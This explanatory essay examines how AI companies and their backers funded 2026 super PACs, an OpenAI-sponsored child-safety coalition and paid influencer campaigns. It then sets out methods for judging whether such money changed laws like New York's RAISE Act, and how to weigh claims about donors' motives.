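Insiders can provide an answer much sooner, but they may know only part of the story or describe it loosely. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published a May 2026 text message in which Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, wrote that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI maintains that its president, Greg Brockman, gave in a personal capacity. Leamer may have meant Brockman's money, so a reporter would still want a record of a payment by the company itself.

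### Two election networks

The networks around Leading the Future and Public First Action take opposite sides in the dispute over AI rules but work in much the same way. In each, a central organisation passes money to one committee that appeals to Democratic voters and another that appeals to Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the investigative group Bellingcat, examined both networks just before the November 2026 midterm elections, using federal filings and more than 300 online video campaigns.

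| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Oppose rules that it thinks constrain innovation | Support AI safety rules |
| Legal form | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) group |
| Largest known funders | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders: $125 million | Anthropic: $40 million |
| Paid to its committee for Democrats | Think Big: $20 million | Jobs and Democracy: $15.4 million |
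| Paid to its committee for Republicans | American Mission: $20 million | Defending Our Values: $7.9 million |

An investigator can follow most of Leading the Future's money with election filings alone. The filings name the donors, record the transfers to Think Big and American Mission, and list what those committees spent on each candidate. They prove payment and a common plan, neither of which anyone involved has hidden. The exception is the money behind Build American AI, the network's non-profit arm, which can't be traced with these filings alone.

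Public First Action, the network's central organisation, is itself a non-profit, so its funding can be traced only in part. After the first quarter of 2026, one of its leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that it had more than $50 million in hand. Its only disclosed donor then was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. At least $30 million had therefore come from sources the public could not identify. Anthropic's known total later rose to $40 million, but even if all of that had already arrived, other donors must have supplied at least $10 million. Anthropic is the network's largest known funder, but outsiders cannot tell what share of the money it gave.

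Transfers between committees make it easy to count the same money twice. Public First Action also gave $1 million to a third super PAC, Public First PAC. Koltai found that Public First PAC had paid out $4.4 million, including $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. Adding up the income of all three committees would count that $4.3 million once when Public First PAC received it and again when the other two did. Public First PAC must also have received at least $3.4 million from sources other than Public First Action, which its filings should identify.

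Totals for Leading the Future also vary. The group announced in the spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed gives $75.1 million for the lead committee alone, and the latest large gift it lists dates from February 2026. Some of the difference probably comes from filing dates and some from which affiliates each total includes, so anyone who quotes a figure should check both.

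Leading the Future funded two committees whose advertisements differ by party. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The rival network also used a separate committee for each party in Texas, where Jobs and Democracy advertised for the Democrat Colin Allred and Defending Our Values for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz. None of these four advertisements mentions AI, and Koltai found that the two networks' advertisements often leave it out.

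Advertisements that avoid mentioning AI are weak evidence of hidden direction. Political groups usually talk about whatever will win votes, and polls showed that distrust of AI crossed party lines, so sponsors had an obvious reason to talk about something else. A voter who looked up Think Big could find its backers. But the advertisements do conceal why those backers care about the race, and a voter who saw only the one for McAdams would not guess that the same donors were praising a "MAGA warrior" elsewhere.

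Spending records are a better guide to the donors' aims than the advertisements are. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million of spending by Leading the Future's network across 50 races. Half of it supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Jobs and Democracy had spent nearly $470,000 supporting Bores by the end of March. The choice of target fits the network's stated opposition to state AI laws, though it doesn't show whether the money changed any result.

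The networks of Public First Action and Leading the Future are both open coalitions, though each has some undisclosed donors. Someone who accused either network of coordination would be right, but its leaders say publicly that it coordinates.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on AI and child safety that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with similar aims, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. On January 9, 2026 the two organisations announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

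OpenAI backed the joint California ballot measure openly. Common Sense Media (2026) put the company's name in the headline of its press release, and its founder, James Steyer, welcomed "OpenAI's full support". Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported the deal the same day. It also noted that the joint version suited AI companies by leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general, whereas Common Sense Media's original proposal would have let private individuals sue.

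The trouble began in the campaign for the measure. The San Francisco Standard reported on April 1, 2026 that child safety groups had joined the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition without knowing that OpenAI was its only funder. Other outlets repeated the story, including Gizmodo in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The fullest of these accounts is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026), published on the blog of a company that sells privacy software. It is openly hostile to OpenAI but includes some details that favor the company.

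According to Zukas, three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition's political committee on January 8, the day before the joint announcement. Emails to child safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March the coalition's public affairs firms began asking groups to endorse general principles on child safety, and these requests did not mention OpenAI. Neither the coalition's homepage nor its list of members mentioned the company.

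The coalition launched on March 17 with fourteen member organisations. Two resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not accuse the senders of lying. Wilkins adds that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join.

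A document in California's public files complicates the claim that OpenAI's role was secret. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form about the company's ownership, names the committee as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a truncated reference to child safety. Ann O'Leary signed it for the company, under penalty of perjury, on January 22. Anyone who knew where to look could have learned nearly two months before the launch that OpenAI was a sponsor. The form does not show how much OpenAI had paid or whether anyone else had contributed.

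Other advocates knew that OpenAI was behind the ballot measure. Before the March emails went out, two groups had circulated a letter warning legislators that the measure could shield AI companies from liability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. On the day the coalition launched, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, announced that it had joined a call for OpenAI to withdraw the measure. But advocates could know that OpenAI supported the measure without knowing that it paid for the coalition. Even reporters who connected OpenAI to the coalition could understate its role. NBC Bay Area described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, according to Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. That phrase makes OpenAI sound like a newcomer to a group that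 its own lawyers had set up.

OpenAI disclosed its support for the measure and, in a state filing, its sponsorship of the committee. The coalition did not tell the groups whose endorsement it sought, or visitors to its website. This matters because a legislator who saw fourteen child safety organisations on a list would naturally assume that they had organised themselves, or at least that they knew who had organised them. After looking at the website, Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". That is a fair description of how the coalition presented itself, even though its sponsor was on file with the state.

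It is less clear who decided to leave OpenAI out. The wording may have changed in March for a legal reason, since disclosure rules for ballot-measure material may not apply to an email about general principles. Even if no rule required it, a consultant could still have named OpenAI. An instruction from OpenAI to omit its name would be conclusive evidence of deliberate concealment by the company, but the published accounts describe no such instruction. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

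The emails also overstated the coalition's political support. They listed the offices of several Assembly members as collaborators, but the members told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. One office did not know who belonged to the coalition. An investigator can check such claims by telephone, which is often quicker than tracing money.

### The Urban Legend links

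The third case began with messages from conservative influencers, who suddenly turned against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. The Republican bill would have let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips. The posts began the day after President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* argued that the influencers seemed to be working from one script. Trump's decision could explain the timing, and an unpaid ally could have supplied a shared script.

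In November the same site published stronger evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely been paid" to promote AI-related articles for over a year. The investigation identified at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different web page, and attributed them to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers. Its evidence came from the links in the posts, which work as follows:

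1. The influencer posts a shortened link from Bitly, a widely used service that hides a link's full address.
2. A reader who clicks on it usually goes first to mycreator.studio, a tracking domain. The address contains a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. That domain sends the reader on to the promoted article almost instantly, so few readers would notice the stop.

Businesses often track clicks, but usually on their own sites. Here an intermediary was counting them, and the next step was to identify it. In 2022, WIRED had identified another domain, exc.to, as one that Urban Legend used. Links from exc.to were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, and an influencer who told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had used links of this kind. Many of the links also end at addresses with a tag that lists "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

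These clues could also have fit a general tracking service that Urban Legend shared with other agencies. In that case, some tags should have included another agency's name without Urban Legend's. Model Republic looked at more than 8,000 posts with links through mycreator.studio, most of them unrelated to AI, and found no tag that included another source's name without Urban Legend's. This is good evidence that the domain belongs to Urban Legend or is used only for its work.

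The evidence that influencers were paid is nearly as strong. An archived copy of Urban Legend's web application from December 2023 contains its terms for influencers, who "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations that the firm tracks. Kaya Jones, an influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links, posted a referral link to Urban Legend and invited followers to become paid influencers. Somebody who copied another person's link would also copy that person's code, so a campaign with many different codes is unlikely to be the work of one paid influencer and many unpaid imitators. But "likely" was the right word, because the links don't show whether anyone was paid and the terms may have changed since 2023.

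The links reveal even less about who hired Urban Legend. They establish a common intermediary, the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, but the firm has many clients and they sometimes want opposite things. Any of several parties could have paid for a given campaign:

- The owner of the promoted page may have wanted more readers.
- A company that the article praised may have paid for the publicity.
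- A political group may have wanted the argument to spread.

Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of articles, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Urban Legend's first link to the piece appeared within two and a half hours of its publication, which suggests that the firm knew the article was coming. Whoever bought the promotion may also have bought the article. Another site, Trending Politics, labelled four of its five promoted articles as sponsored but did not identify the sponsor.

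There is evidence about the client for a few campaigns. One influencer's post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. WIRED had earlier linked that group to payments for influencers who praised American AI and warned about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior adviser to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group linked to David Sacks. A connection through an author is weaker evidence than a disclosure, because anyone can pay to promote someone else's article.

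The campaigns probably did not all have the same sponsor. Many of the promoted articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or insufficiently loyal to the Trump administration, yet OpenAI's president helps fund the network that includes Build American AI. Three of the articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. Nvidia benefited from several campaigns, but as with the fake accounts, nobody has shown that it paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment. More links probably would not show who paid, but a contract, an invoice or a former employee's account could.

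Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against the conduct of AI companies and that OpenAI has subpoenaed. It is therefore likely to look harder for hidden money on the industry's side than among safety advocates. But readers can check its central evidence for themselves, because it published its data and anyone can follow the links that still work. The reporters also included findings that did not fit a simple story about the AI industry, such as the attacks on OpenAI and the three pro-safety articles. The publisher's possible bias matters more when considering what it chose not to investigate.

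Later coverage stated the findings with more certainty. Five days later, TechRadar published *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026), whose headline dropped the word "likely". Its summary described more than 80 influencers "paid to push Nvidia AI chip exports to China", but that number covered all of the AI campaigns, including those about "woke" chatbots. A reader who saw only this article would think that investigators had proved the payments and linked every influencer to the push for Nvidia exports.

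## How to test whether a campaign changed the outcome

A contract showing who paid Urban Legend's influencers would not show that their posts changed American policy on chip exports. To judge that, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe this directly, so any claim that lobbyists killed or weakened a law rests on a comparison, such as with an earlier draft, a similar bill that met no opposition, or what the decision-maker believed before the lobbying began.

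### Why a real campaign may have changed nothing

The decision-maker may have agreed with the campaign from the start. A governor who dislikes regulating start-ups may veto a bill that start-ups campaigned against, and would have vetoed it even without the campaign.

An outcome may also have several causes, each of which was enough on its own. Suppose a governor will reject a bill if the state's largest employers object, and will also reject it if the federal government threatens to sue. If both happen, removing either one would not change the result. The employers' campaign was then sufficient for the rejection but not necessary, so the claim that "the campaign killed the bill" is only partly true.

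Lobbyists also choose their cases, and one who takes only winnable cases will have an impressive record even if the work adds little. The opposite bias exists too, because companies often spend most when they expect to lose. Heavy spending can then coincide with defeat even if it helped.

Both sides tend to exaggerate what lobbying achieved. Lobbyists want credit from their clients, and a bill's defeated supporters would rather blame money than their own drafting or vote-counting. So even when both sides say a campaign was decisive, that is weak evidence that it was.

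Claims about effect can also be a matter of degree. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a veto with the campaign and *p*₀ the chance without it. If the campaign never backfires, the probability that an actual veto depended on it is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a veto from 60% to 80%. Its backers may think that well worth the cost. But if the governor vetoes the bill, the probability that the campaign made the difference is only 25%.

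### Three ways to measure influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür described three standard methods and recommended combining them, because their weaknesses differ.

One method is process tracing, which for lobbying means following a campaign from a group's aims to any change in the measure's text. It can show how influence worked, but the decisive conversation may have left no record. Researchers may also mistake access for influence, since an official can meet a lobbyist repeatedly and ignore the advice. Each case takes so much work that few researchers can study enough of them to generalise.

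Researchers using the attributed influence method ask participants or outside experts who had influence. This is quick, and well-placed people may know things that no document records. But the answers measure reputation for influence. A trade association may overstate its power to impress its members or understate it to avoid provoking its opponents, and few officials will admit that a lobbyist changed their mind.

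*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named the capture of academic research. The study is a useful record of what specialists feared before the AI super PACs existed, and it gives a list of channels to check. It does not show that companies changed any particular law, especially one that came after the study.

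The third method, preference attainment, measures how closely a policy outcome matches what an actor asked for. Because it compares only positions and results, it can detect influence through any channel, including secret ones, but it can't distinguish influence from luck. It also depends on knowing what a group really wanted, and groups often demand more than they expect to get.

David Lowery, another political scientist, doubted that such measurements could settle much. In *Lobbying Influence* (2013), he asked why researchers so rarely find strong effects when so many people are sure that lobbyists are powerful. The effects may be small, but studies may also miss them, for instance when a group keeps a proposal off the agenda and there is no decision to examine. Some lobbying also isn't mainly meant to change policy, because an association may campaign on a hopeless issue to show its members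 that it is working for them. A study that finds no influence is therefore hard to interpret, which is a good reason to draw modest conclusions but not to assert an effect without evidence.

### Money and the status quo in 98 policy fights

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of the question, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided selecting famous cases. They drew lobbyists at random from federal lobbying reports, weighting the draw towards more active organisations, and asked each lobbyist which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, many with almost no press coverage. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, identified the sides in each dispute and followed the issues for about four years to see who got what they wanted.

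About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The best predictor was the existing policy, because its defenders usually only had to block action at one stage, while its opponents had to win at every stage. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot.

The weak link between money and policy outcomes has several explanations, and some of them leave room for money to matter. Rich and poor groups often fought on the same side, so the two sides' resources were more equal than those of individual lobbyists. A large campaign also tends to provoke a counter-campaign. Existing policy reflects earlier contests that wealthy groups may have won, and lobbyists seldom took up the concerns of poor people.

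The study implies that AI safety bills, like other proposals for change, usually fail, so the opponents' budget may explain little when one dies in committee. But the 60% figure comes from federal politics a generation ago and does not apply to a bill that has passed both houses of a state legislature. Such a bill has already overcome most of the advantages of the status quo, so a veto or a rewrite needs a more specific explanation.

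### New York's RAISE Act before and after

The RAISE Act suits a test of preference attainment because opponents stated their objections before Governor Hochul changed it. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Hochul signed it on December 19, after legislators agreed to revise it in the next session through what is known in New York as a chapter amendment. According to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, she signed the revisions on March 27, 2026. Most accounts use "signed version" to mean the terms agreed in December.

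The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, told legislative leaders that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It also objected to holding developers liable for uses they can't control and to using "outdated metrics" to decide which models to cover. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned that the bill's compliance costs would "crush small startups".

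| Issue | Bill passed in June 2025 | Opponents' position | Terms agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Would block open-source releases | Ban removed |
| Companies covered | Set by the computing power and cost of training | Outdated metrics, burden on start-ups | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
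| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | Too much legal risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Obligations impractical | Within 72 hours |
| University research | Exempt | Unfair to company laboratories | Exempt |
| A state law at all | Yes | Reject the bill | Yes |

The removal of the release ban was the largest change. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025, The Verge) called the result a rewrite "much more favorable to tech companies". The June bill allowed 72 hours for reporting incidents, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the same figure for the signed terms, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Field, however, reported that Hochul had lengthened the deadline. California allows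 15 days in most cases, so New York stayed stricter on this point.

How well the industry did depends on what the result is compared with. Suppose no law scores 0 for strictness, the June bill 10 and the signed terms 4 (these numbers are invented). A company that wanted no law got 60% of the way from the June bill to its goal. A company that wanted New York to copy California may have got nearly everything it wanted. But compared with the law before 2025, when New York had no such rules, both companies faced new obligations.

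What groups say afterwards is a poor guide to which of these goals they had. On the day the law was signed, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment with California as "a positive step". It may have wanted that alignment all along, or it may have been making the best of a law it would have preferred to stop.

The match shows that opponents got much of what they asked for, but other causes could have produced it, such as Hochul's habit of rewriting bills. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* reported in June 2025 that she had negotiated chapter amendments to roughly one in seven bills sent to her, more than any predecessor. Technology companies presumably didn't fight most of those bills, though a rewrite as thorough as this one must be rarer than one in seven.

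Another possible explanation is California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It gave Hochul a tested text and a reason to want the same rules in both states. Copying it would have removed the release ban even if no lobbyist had mentioned the ban. Industry pressure could still have mattered indirectly. Californian legislators wrote SB 53 after Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, so the companies may have shaped New York's law by influencing the wording of California's.

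The federal government was also applying pressure. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the bill eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The order might explain a late concession, but not anything Hochul had proposed before it, unless her staff knew it was coming.

The negotiations are consistent with a governor who wanted a weaker law and legislators who resisted. City & State (2025) described Hochul's first proposal as "a complete rewrite" and reported that legislative leaders then strengthened it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, wrote that the changes came after industry pressure "collided with" the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Industry pressure probably contributed, because companies were lobbying Hochul when she made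 her changes, and the changes mostly went in the direction they wanted. How much it contributed is unknown.

The best further evidence would be Hochul's first draft and her office's correspondence from the preceding weeks. The case for influence would be much stronger if the draft contained language a company had sent her that did not come from California's law. Unlike California's, New York's public-records law has no special exemption for the governor's correspondence, so a reporter could request messages from lobbyists.

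### The AI Alliance's advertisements and its universities

The AI Alliance also advertised against the bill, starting on November 23, 2025, with ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field estimated from Meta's advertising library that the ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people, at about a cent per person.

The advertisements probably didn't cause the rewrite. The campaign ran for less than four weeks before Hochul signed, and other opponents had been working for months. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that a single industry group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year. If Hochul's staff drafted the rewrite before November 23, the advertisements can't have prompted it, and could at most have made her less willing to compromise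 afterwards.

The Alliance's members include Meta, IBM and Intel, but also New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked nine academic members whether they knew that they had "inadvertently" become part of the campaign. Eight did not respond, and Northeastern University replied but did not comment before publication. No published evidence shows that any university approved or objected to the advertisements. The headline's description of universities as "part of the push against" the bill is therefore stronger than the reporting supports.

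The bill exempted the universities' academic research, so they had less to fear from it than Meta did. But the AI Alliance argued on its campaign page that companies might end research collaborations with academics in New York to avoid liability, which would have cost some universities money. Membership alone can't show whether a university accepted that argument, but a vote by the members or an email asking them to approve the advertisements could. There is also no evidence that Hochul's staff mistook the membership list for a list of opponents.

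### Alex Bores and the 2026 elections

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, then became the target of the most expensive AI campaign of the 2026 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that the networks around Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat.

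Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gave a higher total than Sledge, with $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the Public First network's share at roughly $13 million. Adding the $8 million spent against Bores brings that close to Sledge's figure. The remaining $6 million or so in Rogelberg's total probably came from pro-safety super PACs outside that network.

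Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, beat Bores on June 23, 2026, with 39% of the vote. Bores lost even though, by every count, the AI groups that supported him had outspent those that attacked him.

Bores's loss doesn't prove that Leading the Future's attacks beat him, because Lasher had advantages that could explain the result without any AI money. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* records that Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring after holding a seat in Congress since 1992, endorsed Lasher on February 9. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to support Lasher, and Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win.

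Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. A backlash could explain the rise in support, but so could the $13 million that Public First's network spent in the same months, and little-known candidates often gain support as a primary approaches. Calvin also has an interest in persuading politicians that they can survive such attacks.

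A narrow margin makes it harder to tell whether a campaign changed the outcome. If Bores lost by a few thousand votes, even a weak advertising campaign could have decided the race, in either direction. The formula for a veto doesn't help here because it assumes that a campaign never backfires. To separate the effects of each side's advertisements, a researcher would need something like a poll of similar voters who had and had not seen them.

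Calvin also took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. A simpler reason for its silence is that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data centers, and told both AI companies on election night not to expect influence over his decisions. Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores without gaining anything in policy. The vote and the policy that follows it are separate outcomes, and a campaign can affect either one alone.

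The network may have been more interested in influencing other politicians than in defeating Bores. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal". If legislators in other states drop AI bills because they fear similar treatment, the campaign will have worked even though Lasher holds much the same views as Bores. To test this, a researcher could compare how many AI safety bills legislators introduce before and after the race, and ask those who dropped bills why they did so. Nobody knows how many legislators kept quiet, but at least one, Doug Fiefia of Utah, did not. He resisted White House pressure to abandon an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a state senate seat on the same day that Bores lost.

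The networks' wider record is also hard to interpret. Kovacevich said that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. A super PAC that backs 20 incumbents, each with a 95% chance of winning without its help, should expect 19 victories even if its advertisements do nothing. A fair test would compare its candidates with similar ones it did not support.

By late October, according to Sledge, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future did not lack money; Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that it held $31.5 million after the second quarter. But spending on safe seats may also be a way to win goodwill from people who are certain to be in Congress. Election results can't be used to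 measure the effect of that spending, because it can't change who wins.

### Donations that came before a decision

Other claims about money rest on the order of events. Campaign Legal Center writes that the AI industry's donations to Trump's political operation after the 2024 election generated "clear 'returns' in the form of policymaking influence". Calling the influence a return assumes that the donations produced it. If Trump would have adopted a favourable policy anyway, the donors benefited from it, but their donations didn't cause it.

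The Lever, an investigative news site, made a more specific claim in September 2026. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) quotes The Lever's summary as "money in, regulations out". The Lever's reporter, Freddy Brewster, described a rule that the Commerce Department proposed on September 11, 2024, under President Biden. It would have required AI companies to report regularly to the government on their most advanced work. Officials said the rule was needed to prevent "dangerous accidents". The Trump administration formally withdrew it in December 2025.

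The dates tell a less simple story. These are the main events in the accounts by Raw Story and Rashid (2026), in *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The Biden administration proposes the rule |
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman, gives $5 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. |
| Nine days later | Trump signs an order ending Biden's AI policies |
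| February and March 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz give several million dollars |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk gives $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman and his wife give $25 million |
| December 2025 | The administration formally withdraws the rule |

The January order was the important decision. It ended the Biden policy that the proposed rule was meant to carry out, so withdrawing the rule was then close to a formality. Nearly nine-tenths of the money in the table arrived after the order. The Brockmans' $25 million came less than three months before the withdrawal, but it can't have caused a decision that Trump had made eight months earlier.

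It is doubtful that even the $5 million that came first changed the outcome, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI two months before officials proposed the rule. But Rashid reports that AI investors were giving millions to Trump's campaign before the election, so donors could have influenced the promise itself. Testing that would require evidence from the spring and summer of 2024, such as drafts of the platform or messages between donors and the people who wrote it.

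Later payments could also be part of a bargain, in which a president acts because he expects donations and donors pay afterwards to keep his favour. But showing this requires evidence of an understanding between them, because donors also give to presidents who have already done what they like. The Lever's account of a "pressure campaign" by AI companies, based on documents it reviewed, is more promising evidence. A document in which a company asked officials to drop the rule would establish that the company made the request. The case that the request had an effect would be strong if officials had planned to keep some form of the rule until they received it.

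A later decision is a better candidate for industry influence. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on advanced AI models, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) relayed reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had opposed the order and that OpenAI had supported it. The objections concerned a specific draft and came shortly before the delay, so they could plausibly have led to it. But the case complicates the idea that the largest donor gets its way, because the postponement went against OpenAI's reported position even though its president and his wife had given MAGA Inc. five times as much as Musk had in the donations that The Lever listed.

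## How to judge claims about the motives of a company or a movement

Proof that a donation changed a policy would not show why the donor gave the money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. Brockman later signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, promising that the company would work with independent auditors. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reported the two acts together and quoted Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future. Blaettler thought some industry leaders only wanted to "pay lip service to regulation". That may be true, but the donation and the signature alone don't show it.

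### Gain, belief, intention and stated reason

Accusations about motive often merge four questions.

| Question | Applied to Brockman's gift | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the actor gain? | Would weaker AI rules make him richer? | Shareholdings, estimates of what the rules would cost |
| What does the actor believe? | Does he think strict rules would do harm? | Private remarks, views he held before he had a stake |
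| What does the actor intend? | What did he want the money to achieve? | Instructions, conditions on the gift, talks with the group |
| What does the actor say? | How did he explain the gift? | Interviews, posts, press releases |

The answers can differ. A company may profit from a veto that it did nothing to bring about. An executive who sincerely thinks a bill is dangerous may talk only about its cost, because that argument persuades more legislators. The executive is then not giving the real reason, even though it is nothing to be ashamed of.

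Accusers usually start by asking who benefits. The Decoder reasoned this way about a separate $25 million that Brockman gave to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. It noted that OpenAI stood to benefit from the relaxed rules Trump had promised, and that large donors "may" hope for access or influence. The word "may" was appropriate, because knowing who benefits can identify suspects but doesn't show what any of them intended. Suppose a bill's failure would save money for fifty companies, and one of them secretly paid for the campaign against it. Knowing who benefits narrows the search to those fifty, but without other evidence, each has only a 2% chance of being the sponsor.

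A large AI company may gain from weak rules because they cost less to follow, and from strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. If an accuser would call the company selfish whichever side it took, self-interest doesn't explain why it chose the side it did.

People often sincerely hold views that also serve their interests. Those who expect AI to do a great deal of good are more likely to start AI companies, and the companies then give them a financial reason to oppose restrictions. People also find it easier to accept arguments that suit them. To separate belief from interest, an investigator can check whether an executive held the same view before owning any shares, and whether engineers with no stake in the company share it. If a view changes whenever the company's interests change, it probably depends on those interests.

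### When a speaker's interest is relevant

Rejecting Build American AI's arguments because of who funds it would be a genetic fallacy. The group argues that Congress should set one national standard for AI instead of letting each state write its own. Anyone can compare the state laws and estimate how much more it costs to follow many of them than one, and Brockman's reasons for funding the network don't affect the result.

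Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's claim that it cannot see into Leading the Future's operations, so the claim deserves less weight than the same statement from an auditor.

Many technical claims can be checked only by people with the relevant expertise. If a company's engineer testifies that a required safety test is impossible to run, most legislators can't check this, but an engineer with no stake in the bill can. Speakers' interests also affect what they leave out. A lobbyist can mislead an audience using only true statements, so a reader who relies on a lobbyist's account should also look for the other side's best evidence.

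### Which groups can have a motive

Claims about what "the AI industry" wants are also hard to judge because not every group can want something. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent only if it has something that works like beliefs about how things are and aims for how they should be, and can act on both.

It must also keep its beliefs and aims reasonably consistent, and majority voting can make them inconsistent. Suppose three directors agree that their company should oppose a bill if and only if the bill is costly and would do nothing for safety.

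| | Is it costly? | Is it useless for safety? | Should the company oppose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

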